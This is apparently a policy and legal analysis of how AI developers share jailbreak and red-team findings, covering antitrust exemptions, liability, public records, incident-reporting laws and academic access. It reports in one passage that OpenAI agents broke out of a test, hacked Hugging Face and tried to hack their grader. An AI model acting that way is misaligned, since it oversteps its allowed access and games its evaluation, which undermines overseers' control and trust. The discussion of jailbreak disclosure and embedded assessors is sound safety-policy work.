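| Agreeing common test standards | Usually rule of reason; depends on the terms | Exchanging tests is protected; a promise to follow them may not be |
| Jointly delaying a release | May be illegal per se | Protected if reducing a listed risk is the exclusive purpose and the companies give notice first |

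Developer A's hypothetical jailbreak would probably qualify because it could help with an offensive cyber weapon, but one that produces convincing scam emails probably would not. Borderline cases could be awkward, since even Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much Amazon's finding on Fable 5 would help an attacker. A company that had to prove "substantial" help might want to settle that question before telling a rival, so the bill could bring back some of the legal review it is meant to remove. A developer could still share a lesser jailbreak under the ordinary rule of reason.

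The bill covers test standards less clearly. Developing and swapping tests for biological weapons capabilities appears to count as exchanging information and assistance. A promise to withhold any model that fails the tests is a limit on release, so the companies would have to give notice. It is unclear whether a promise to run the tests and publish the scores would count as either an exchange or a limit on AI.

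The bill would change the law most for joint delays. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department, but they would not need its permission or have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It also exempts the notices from public records requests, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn from the government that the largest developers had agreed to hold back a product.

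Companies may find the exclusive purpose hardest to prove for distillation, the sponsors' main example. A developer that helps shut out a copier protects both national security and its own sales, and a court could easily decide that protecting sales was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose. A joint decision to close a copier's accounts could also fall under the ban on boycotts. That ban applies only to the exemption for exchanges, so the companies might avoid it by treating the decision as a limit on the use of AI and giving notice. The bill does not settle whether that would work.

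### Who the exemption covers

Both exemptions apply to arrangements between "non-Federal entities", a term the bill takes from the 2015 act on sharing cyber threats. The term covers companies, non-profits, universities and state governments, but not US federal agencies or foreign governments. A developer's reports to CAISI or UK AISI would therefore fall outside both exemptions. This should rarely matter, since neither institute competes with developers. But if CAISI passed A's jailbreak on to B, the two companies could not be sure they were exempt.

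The bill covers academic defenders, so FMF members could send a university group a jailbreak on the same terms as they send it to each other, provided the group had suitable controls and used it for security research. Even without the bill, antitrust law is a poor explanation for leaving academics out, because a university group that builds defences is not usually a competitor. A small AI company that wanted to join would raise more of the ordinary antitrust questions. The bill would protect exchanges with it too, but would not require existing members to admit anyone.

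### The attempt to use the defence bill

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican who later sponsored the July bill, had proposed an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is dated 18 June.

The June text gave the government more control. Companies planning a delay had to notify both the Justice Department and the FTC. Either agency could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A company could have met the stated conditions and still lost its protection because an official changed their mind. The July bill leaves out the FTC's special role and requires proof in court, which gives companies more certainty. It also names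 distillation in the first of its six risks. The June text mentioned only theft and other misuse by foreign countries there, and dealt with distillation under unauthorised access.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that supporters in the Senate had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. By the time of that report, on 17 September, a dispute over AI safety in Washington had made the effort more prominent. By early December, there had been no report that Congress had enacted the exemption, in the defence bill or on its own, and developers still have to work under the present law.

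### Two requests in one dispute

The autumn dispute was mostly about slowing AI development. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote in an essay that the company would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. A developer that wants to share a jailbreak with a rival is asking for much less. But the July bill combines the two requests, so opposition to joint delays could also block protection for sharing findings.

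Ferguson responded to the call for a slowdown on 15 September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson said companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes the exemption as one that would let companies agree on limits to development.

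In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks. By then, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out. The Law360 article, too, was about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

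These objections are much weaker against exchanges of jailbreaks, because a company that learns of a flaw in its model does not gain control over anyone else's output. A milder version of Ferguson's concern still applies, since members of a closed channel learn of attacks that a start-up outside it never sees. If regulators required every developer to resist those attacks, the start-up would have to find them on its own. Opening the channel to smaller developers would address this concern better than denying its members legal protection.

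Some lawyers think no exemption is needed even for wider cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a special exemption, though many wanted official guidance or quick business review letters. The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers do not show whether they would oppose a narrower exemption for sharing findings.

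One expert preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a law. But agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024. Guidance would also leave companies open to private lawsuits and state claims, as the 2014 statement on cybersecurity did. The bill would not stop people from suing either, but it would give a company a defence that a court would have to consider.

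Opponents of an exemption have the better argument on jailbreaks. Sharing them is probably already legal, and clear guidance and a business review letter for the FMF's procedure would remove most of the remaining doubt. Companies would still face some risk of a private lawsuit, though a plaintiff would probably have little to complain about. An exemption would matter more to a start-up that cannot afford a long legal review.

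Joint delays are different, because the agencies cannot change how courts treat limits on output. If such delays are ever necessary, only Congress can make them reasonably safe for the companies. Just Security gives an example that involves no general slowdown. Several developers might be willing to give the government 90 days with a new model instead of the June order's 30, but only if their rivals did the same, and agreeing to do so could break the law.

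It is less clear whether the bill protects enough against collusion. A Just Security article calls abuse "highly unlikely", given the burden of proof, the notice and the Justice Department's power to go to court, though its writers advised the bill's sponsors. The department would have to judge a technical claim about danger using information mostly from the companies, and nothing in the bill requires a delay to end.

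Felstead suggests a narrower way to permit delays. Congress could amend the joint research act to allow limits on output when developers discover a specific vulnerability or dangerous capability, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. It could also require developers to stop work when a model crosses a defined threshold. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring with each other, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. One of the Chamber's experts likewise preferred regulation set in advance. Either approach would require Congress to agree on when AI is too dangerous to release, a decision the July bill leaves to the companies.

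### Europe and Britain

A US exemption would not protect developers elsewhere. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress. To qualify, the companies must pass on a fair share of the benefit to consumers, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. British law has a similar test.

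The EU considers joint research most likely to bring progress when companies contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities", in a passage that Felstead quotes. Developers whose red teams find different weaknesses could use that reasoning to justify pooling their findings. Neither the European Commission nor Britain's Competition and Markets Authority appears to have published guidance on exchanging AI safety findings. In September the EU's top antitrust official raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies and said, according to Law360's headline, that competition in AI "mitigates risk". A developer that joined a pause under an American exemption could still face an EU or British investigation.

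## Liability, secrecy and public records

A company lawyer might have reasons besides antitrust law to stop Developer A from sending its jailbreak to a rival or a government institute. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value if firms fear penalties or lawsuits, but it names no statute or court case behind those fears. Some of the fears have a firm legal basis, while others are guesses about how courts would treat a new kind of information.

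### Proof that a company knew

The best-founded fear is that a shared finding will be used in court against the developer that shared it. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts ask what dangers the company could foresee, and a dated message in which A describes a jailbreak of its own model proves that A knew of the danger. If A then left the flaw unfixed for four months and a criminal used it, the message could also support punitive damages, which many states allow when a defendant knowingly disregarded a danger.

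A confidentiality agreement would not keep shared red-team findings out of court. Federal rules let each side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents unless a legal privilege protects them, and companies often overestimate what privilege covers. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also given copies to about 50 employees and four regulators.

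How far this applies to AI is less certain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but that case did not involve a jailbreak. No court appears to have held a developer liable because it had told a rival about a jailbreak. A plaintiff would also have to show that the developer was responsible for what a criminal did with its model.

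Sharing probably adds less to A's risk than lawyers fear, because A's own red-team records already prove what it knew. Evidence that A warned others and repaired its model quickly would even help its defence. Sharing changes Developer B's position more, because B can no longer say that it had never heard of the problem. A firm that can't act on its rivals' findings may therefore prefer not to receive them.

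A recent lawsuit gives AI companies reason to be careful about what they say. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and another developer, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could also request private statements.

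Congress might also give more legal weight to what developers know. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

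### Trade secrets and exports

US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court said that a company loses its right in a secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it. A developer that shares red-team findings carelessly could therefore lose trade-secret protection for them, but a written promise of confidentiality from the recipient removes most of that risk.

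A jailbreak is a weak trade secret, since anyone with access to the chatbot might discover it. Related material may be more valuable. For example, Anthropic let government testers see its classifiers' scores, which a rival could use to learn how the filters work. A developer can protect itself by sharing the prompts without the scores.

The fear of export law is more speculative. Under the main US export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even within one office in California. These rules largely exclude published information. A could therefore, in principle, need a licence to send B's foreign engineers a document that it could lawfully have posted online.

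A jailbreak is probably not controlled technology. The regulations cover some technology for breaking into computers, but they exempt disclosing a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it. The chatbot's harmful answers are a bigger problem, because detailed instructions for producing a chemical weapon could be controlled whoever wrote them. A would be wise to remove most of the answer before sending anything abroad or to a team with foreign members.

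No developer appears to have faced a penalty for exporting a jailbreak. But the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 in response to Amazon's finding, so lawyers have some reason to be nervous. Meserole had asked for guidance on export law a week before the restriction.

### One finding in a US agency's files

Suppose A sends its jailbreak to CAISI, and a journalist requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can make a request, and the agency normally has 20 working days to answer. The law covers records that an agency has obtained and controls. If A had only shown the material to CAISI's staff on A's own computers, the staff's notes might be the only records to request.

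The exemption A would rely on protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", and a company counts as a person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. A should therefore get that promise in writing. CAISI would normally have to warn A before releasing anything A had marked confidential, and A could sue to stop the release.

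The information must also be commercial. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023, in a case about suppliers of execution drugs, that information does not become commercial just because its release would hurt a company's business. Details of how A's safeguards work would probably qualify as commercial, but a bare statement that A's chatbot failed 40 times out of 50 might not. The agency has to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the protected parts, so the journalist could receive the failure rate with the rest of the record redacted.

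If CAISI discovers the jailbreak itself, A has a weaker claim to the exemption, because the agency did not obtain its own test results from anyone. The exemption would still cover confidential details from A that appear in the results. A separate law lets agencies withhold the results of cooperative research agreements for up to five years if those results would have been confidential had a company supplied them. It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with developers are cooperative research agreements under that law.

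There is also no general exemption for information just because it is dangerous. Agencies used to withhold such material under an exemption for internal personnel rules, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), which concerned maps of explosives storage. An agency could classify a working attack on national security grounds, but it would then have trouble sharing the prompts with engineers who lack security clearances.

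Two other laws might help A. The 2015 act on sharing cyber threats would keep the prompts from the journalist if the prompts count as a threat indicator. A 2002 law protects information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security, and generally bars its direct use in civil lawsuits. To get that protection, A would have to send the finding to that department with the right label, and CAISI is in the Commerce Department. The July antitrust bill would not help here, since its records exemption covers only notices of joint delays or limits.

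Regulators can still obtain a finding that is kept from the public. CAISI cannot fine anyone, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the commission can also treat poor data security as an unfair practice. If A advertised its chatbot as secure while telling CAISI that it wasn't, the commission would have reason to investigate. Outside the 2015 act's limits, no general rule stops one agency from passing the finding to another. A could ask CAISI to promise not to share it, but the commission could still demand A's own records.

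No court appears to have decided whether the public can obtain a jailbreak from an agency's files. A statute or a case supports each step above, but the outcome for a real jailbreak is conjecture. Meserole's request for guidance on this point suggests that the FMF's members don't know the answer either.

### Confidentiality in Europe and Britain

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information that they receive under the act, and to request only what they strictly need. The public can ask for Commission documents under a separate law. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If disclosure would harm public security, the Commission can refuse without weighing the public interest.

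Companies can sign the act's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the act. Signatories also agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where the public needs the information to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

In the EU, a developer has more reason to worry about enforcement than about leaks. The Commission's AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the AI Act, and Article 78 does not stop it from using a report against the company that sent it. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

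UK AISI has no such powers, so telling it about a flaw carries less risk of a penalty. But it is part of a government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act applies to it. One exemption covers information that someone outside government supplied in confidence, and another covers material whose release would harm commercial interests. The commercial exemption applies only if secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. As in the US, the confidentiality exemption is a better fit for information A sends than for what the institute discovers itself, though the institute could also cite national security.

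### When a company has to report

Developers share findings with rivals or institutes voluntarily, but some laws require them to report particular kinds of incidents when they happen. California's SB 53 has required this since 1 January 2026 of developers whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU duty applies to models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

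| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025; Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm; injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; some dangerous deception of the developer | Largely the same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law |
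| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
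| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Largely follows California | Article 78 |

The code gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It binds only signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the act's basic reporting duty still applies to it.

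A's jailbreak would trigger none of these duties while only testers had used it. If a criminal used it to shut down a hospital's network, a signatory would have two days from learning that its model was involved to send the AI Office a first report. California might still require nothing, because its definition of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

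In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get better results. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Whether SB 53 covers the incident depends on its clause about deception. Lawyers could argue either side, because the clause does not require an injury, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

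The federal government has no comparable statute. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that the unpublished White House framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real incidents caused by unreleased models. The White House task force later demanded reports but attached no penalties.

### Whether sharing should set off a report

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wants lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that if joining an exchange exposed firms to reporting duties, they would "rationally limit what they share". Sharing of near misses would fall most, since these are useful as early warnings but often fall below the threshold for a formal report. The FMF also thinks short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company has already worked out what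 went wrong. The FMF stated in slides for a NIST workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

Present law is mostly consistent with the FMF's principle. In California, New York and the EU, the duty to report an incident depends on what happened, not on whom the company told. The EU code comes closest to an exception. Signatories must explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must update that explanation if they have good reason to think it no longer holds. If A shared a jailbreak with B, that could give B such a reason, and B would then have to update its explanation. A strict version of the FMF's principle would release B from that duty, and it is hard to see why the public should want that.

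Critics worry that companies could use a private forum to keep serious flaws from regulators, and they have some grounds for distrust. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been open enough about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for mandatory standards and independent audits. Their letter does not discuss the FMF's exchange or show that anyone has misused it.

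The objection has little force against the current incident laws. If A's model killed someone in Germany, A would still have to tell the AI Office, even if it had told B and C. But those laws do not cover a dangerous jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone. In California, A could legally share one with five competitors and no government. The FMF did not create this gap, but its exchange lets companies say they have dealt with a flaw responsibly when no public authority knows about it.

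Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict since the 1970s. American pilots can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator may not use these reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Pilots and airlines must still report accidents to the government separately. Under the same arrangement for AI, sharing a finding would neither create a reporting duty nor satisfy one. A neutral body would also publish what it learned, which the FMF has mostly not done so far.

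If a company misclassified a serious incident as a near miss, someone inside it would still have to notice. SB 53 helps by barring developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from warning the authorities of a catastrophic danger, and a forum's confidentiality rules could not override that. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, who would report incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary White House accord of late September includes audits and board oversight. These measures would be more useful if the outsiders could compare a company's internal findings with both what it shared and what it reported.

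### What the companies asked for in September

On 15 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI labs were asking for "a liability exemption" and that Congress should refuse. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold developers liable for what they build. He seemed to be rejecting immunity from lawsuits by people harmed by AI, but there is no public record that the companies requested such immunity that month.

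Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, cites a request in Amodei's essay and OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. Stan identifies this as an antitrust waiver. The Illinois bill would have done what Bessent described, but it was a state bill, and OpenAI had backed it earlier.

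According to Law360, the broad exemption the companies sought was also from antitrust law. That month, OpenAI publicly asked Congress for rules that would have added to its own duties, including testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for federal legislation in November, none of them a liability exemption. Companies may have asked for more in private meetings, but nothing published shows it.

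Bessent repeated this position on CNBC the following week, saying the government would not give the labs a "liability shield". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

Bessent had a good argument against exempting developers from liability, since a developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. But the companies do not seem to have asked for that exemption. An antitrust waiver would have left developers with the same reason to prevent harm, because an injured person could still sue. Any one lab can slow down alone, but Amodei was asking for permission for labs to slow down together.

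The confusion matters because a waiver for "safety conversations" might have covered red-team findings, and the administration rejected it as part of something much larger. A protection for sharing could be narrow enough to meet Bessent's objection. Under a 2005 law on patient safety, US hospitals can send reports of medical errors to specialist organisations, and patients who sue generally cannot use those reports as evidence, though they can still use the original medical records. A similar rule for AI would keep A's message to B out of court without protecting A's own test logs or changing its liability for a flaw it failed to fix.

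## Testimony and surveys: whether academic defenders are shut out

Closed channels could prevent academic defenders from seeing findings that companies and governments hold in confidence, and from reporting their own findings without giving up the right to publish them.

### Receiving confidential findings

The Frontier Model Forum limits its exchange to member firms, so a university group cannot join, however careful it is. The Forum hopes to share unpublished tools more widely, and academics might eventually receive some of them, but it has given no criteria for choosing recipients.

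The rule excludes academic work more than academics. Some AI professors also work part-time for companies, and one employed by a member firm could presumably see shared jailbreaks but could not take them back to the university or publish them in a paper.

UK AISI has published at least one of its own attack methods, but neither it nor CAISI appears to have a public procedure for university groups to apply to see a developer's jailbreaks.

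### Reporting a finding and keeping the right to publish

Academics have several places to send a finding of their own. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI*. Nine allow public disclosure, including systems that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run for security vulnerabilities, and three let the reporter stay anonymous. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, but a reporter cannot assume that a particular recipient will warn anyone else.

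Companies set stricter rules when they pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's is by invitation only. A company may therefore let a researcher publish a software flaw but not a jailbreak that gets its model to help with a biological weapon.

A doctoral student who discovered such a jailbreak could earn money through the bounty and have permission to test, but would have to leave the result out of the thesis. Secrecy is reasonable for a prompt that still works, but Anthropic's terms also cover general descriptions of jailbreaks the company has already fixed, where secrecy is harder to justify.

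Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers had not heard of the existing reporting channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that even fewer knew about coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center. People post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Some findings may therefore not reach developers because researchers do not know about the channels, even where no rule prevents them from reporting.

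Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a researcher fill in one form and choose which developers, coordinators and incident databases receive it. The researcher can also download the report and send it personally. Using a single form avoids duplicated work and gets a warning to several companies at once, but it does not change any company's terms on publication.

### What researchers say about their working conditions

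A student who avoids the bounty is still bound by companies' terms of service, which generally forbid users to seek harmful answers, whatever the reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers feared that companies would suspend their accounts or sue them. A suspension can also interrupt a researcher's other projects, which often depend on the same models.

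The paper describes several effects of this uncertainty. Some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce. Researchers also had a reason to study milder attacks instead of dangerous ones. People with connections at a company seemed more likely to get into its access programme, while others might never hear back.

The paper's 23 authors drew these observations from their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. They did not survey a defined group, so the paper cannot show how common the problems were. One case of suspended accounts cited in the paper involved Reid Southen, one of its authors. Southen and Gary Marcus had been showing that an image generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films. The case shows that a company may suspend people who test its product, but it did not involve jailbreaks.

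As a remedy, the paper proposes two kinds of safe harbour:

- In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy.
- In a technical safe harbour, the company also protects researchers from account suspensions. It could let trusted universities or non-profits decide whose accounts qualify, or explain each suspension and offer an appeal.

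The main difficulty is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Letting universities verify researchers would help, because they know their own staff and students, but it would leave out independent researchers unless a non-profit vouched for them. Both protections would make it easier for academics to discover and publish attacks, but would not give them any of the attacks that companies already hold.

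In March 2025, Longpre and many of the same colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws and include legal protection, and a way to distribute each report to everyone it affects. The paper draws on the judgement of experts in software security, machine learning, law and policy rather than on a survey of researchers.

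The most clearly described consultation is the one for the FLARE-AI reporting form. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including 14 academics, 9 people from AI developers and one from the FMF. Security researchers tried the form by reporting flaws they had already found. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on the reports. Because the consultation was about the form's design, it did not measure how often secrecy had stopped anyone's research. All 14 academics came from six well-known American universities, whose researchers probably have better contacts at AI companies than most academics do.

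Access to the models themselves may also be getting worse. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that terms of service typically become stricter over time, and that some now prevent academics from testing models for uses such as job interviews and police interviews. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit good-faith research, including on sensitive topics, with ethical oversight. Universities already sign similar licences for companies' software and datasets, which their lawyers could use as a starting point.

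### How exclusion could weaken defences

Scientists normally test a result by repeating the experiment. If Developer A reports that a new filter blocks 99% of attacks but keeps the attacks secret, academics cannot repeat the test or check whether the attacks were difficult to block. Academics can attack the filter themselves, but if their results differed from the developer's, the disagreement would be hard to settle because the two sides would have used different attacks.

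Academics may also build defences against outdated attacks. Suppose a university's filter blocks 95% of published attacks but only 60% of those in confidential collections. If 30% of a skilled attacker's methods resemble the confidential attacks and the rest resemble published ones, about 15.5% of that attacker's attempts will get through, roughly three times the 5% the university would expect from its own tests.

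The percentages are invented, although *JailbreaksOverTime* did find that filters trained only once performed poorly against newer attacks. Nobody appears to have measured how much worse academic defences perform against confidential collections.

Secrecy also lets companies judge whether their own fixes work. Government institutes are only a partial check, because the public usually learns their results from the developer. A university group with the original prompts could rerun them and try variations, without depending on the company's goodwill for its budget or next project.

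Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards for the risk of losing control of AI cannot rest on judgements whose basis is hidden, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because an evaluator can at least count how often one works. But researchers still disagree about how severe a jailbreak is and how long a repair should take, and they would settle those questions faster with shared evidence.

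### The case for restriction

Every additional recipient is a possible source of a leak, and organisations that hold sensitive material about AI models attract attackers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake.

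METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it spent more on security afterwards. The incidents show that the risk to a small research organisation is real, but there are no comparable figures to establish whether universities are less secure than companies.

A restricted finding may also still be published later in a safer form, such as Anthropic's general descriptions of the weaknesses government testers found. Academics can learn from such material without receiving a working attack on a current product. They can also develop their own attacks from public techniques.

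Criminals can do that too, so restriction makes most sense for the attacks that are hardest to rediscover. Those are also the attacks academics would find most useful, because their own tests are least likely to include them.

### Vetted access and delayed release

A developer can reduce the risk by choosing its outside researchers. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given selected organisations early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test abilities such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI chooses organisations with expertise in these subjects, so a capable but little-known university group may have trouble getting access. Access lets a team produce its own findings but does not entitle it to see other people's.

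A vetted scheme for sharing jailbreaks could require a university to check its researchers and keep the prompts on a secure computer. The researchers could publish their defence, its success rate and a general description of the attacks. The developer could remove working prompts from the paper, but not an unfavourable result. It would still risk a leak, but less than if it gave all academics access. No developer or industry body appears to run such a scheme.

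With delayed release, nobody has to qualify for access, because everyone gets the published version at the same time. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, academics would learn in general terms how the attack works but would have to write their own prompts to test a defence.

Companies like to keep some control over when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. With a fixed period, academics would know when to expect the material, but an open-ended one might never end for a jailbreak that has no lasting fix.

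### Test servers that hide the attacks

Academics could also test a defence without seeing the attacks. A researcher would upload a filter to a server that holds confidential jailbreaks. The server would run the filter on them without internet access and return a score. The organisers of the second attack competition already offer academics something close to this on request.

How much such a server leaks depends on what it reports. Suppose it holds 1,000 prompts and returns only the number that the filter blocked. There are 1,001 possible scores, so each submission reveals at most about 10 bits of information. English text contains roughly one bit per character, so a prompt of 1,000 characters contains about 1,000 bits. Someone who designed a filter to extract that prompt through its scores would need about 100 submissions, which would take 20 months with a limit of five a month. If the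 server reported the result for every prompt, a single submission could reveal up to 1,000 bits.

The same restriction makes the server less useful to honest researchers. From a score of 88%, they can learn that 12% of attacks got through, but not which kinds or why. The server could group failures by technique and report a few totals, which would help without revealing much more. Researchers could also overfit to the server's attacks by repeatedly adjusting a filter until its score improved, so the organisers would need to add new attacks regularly.

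A server would allow fair comparisons between academic and commercial defences, and researchers could publish their scores without redaction. It would be much less useful for discovering a new kind of defence, since that often starts with studying how an attack works.

### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR can examine that material and publish its conclusions.

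OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and listed four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study what happens inside models.

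The table gives the terms of the three arrangements with the most detailed public accounts. The terms come from Anthropic, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

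| Arrangement | Who takes part | What the company can have removed | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Certain sensitive information | Results of its risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |
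| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results on released models only, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) also stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

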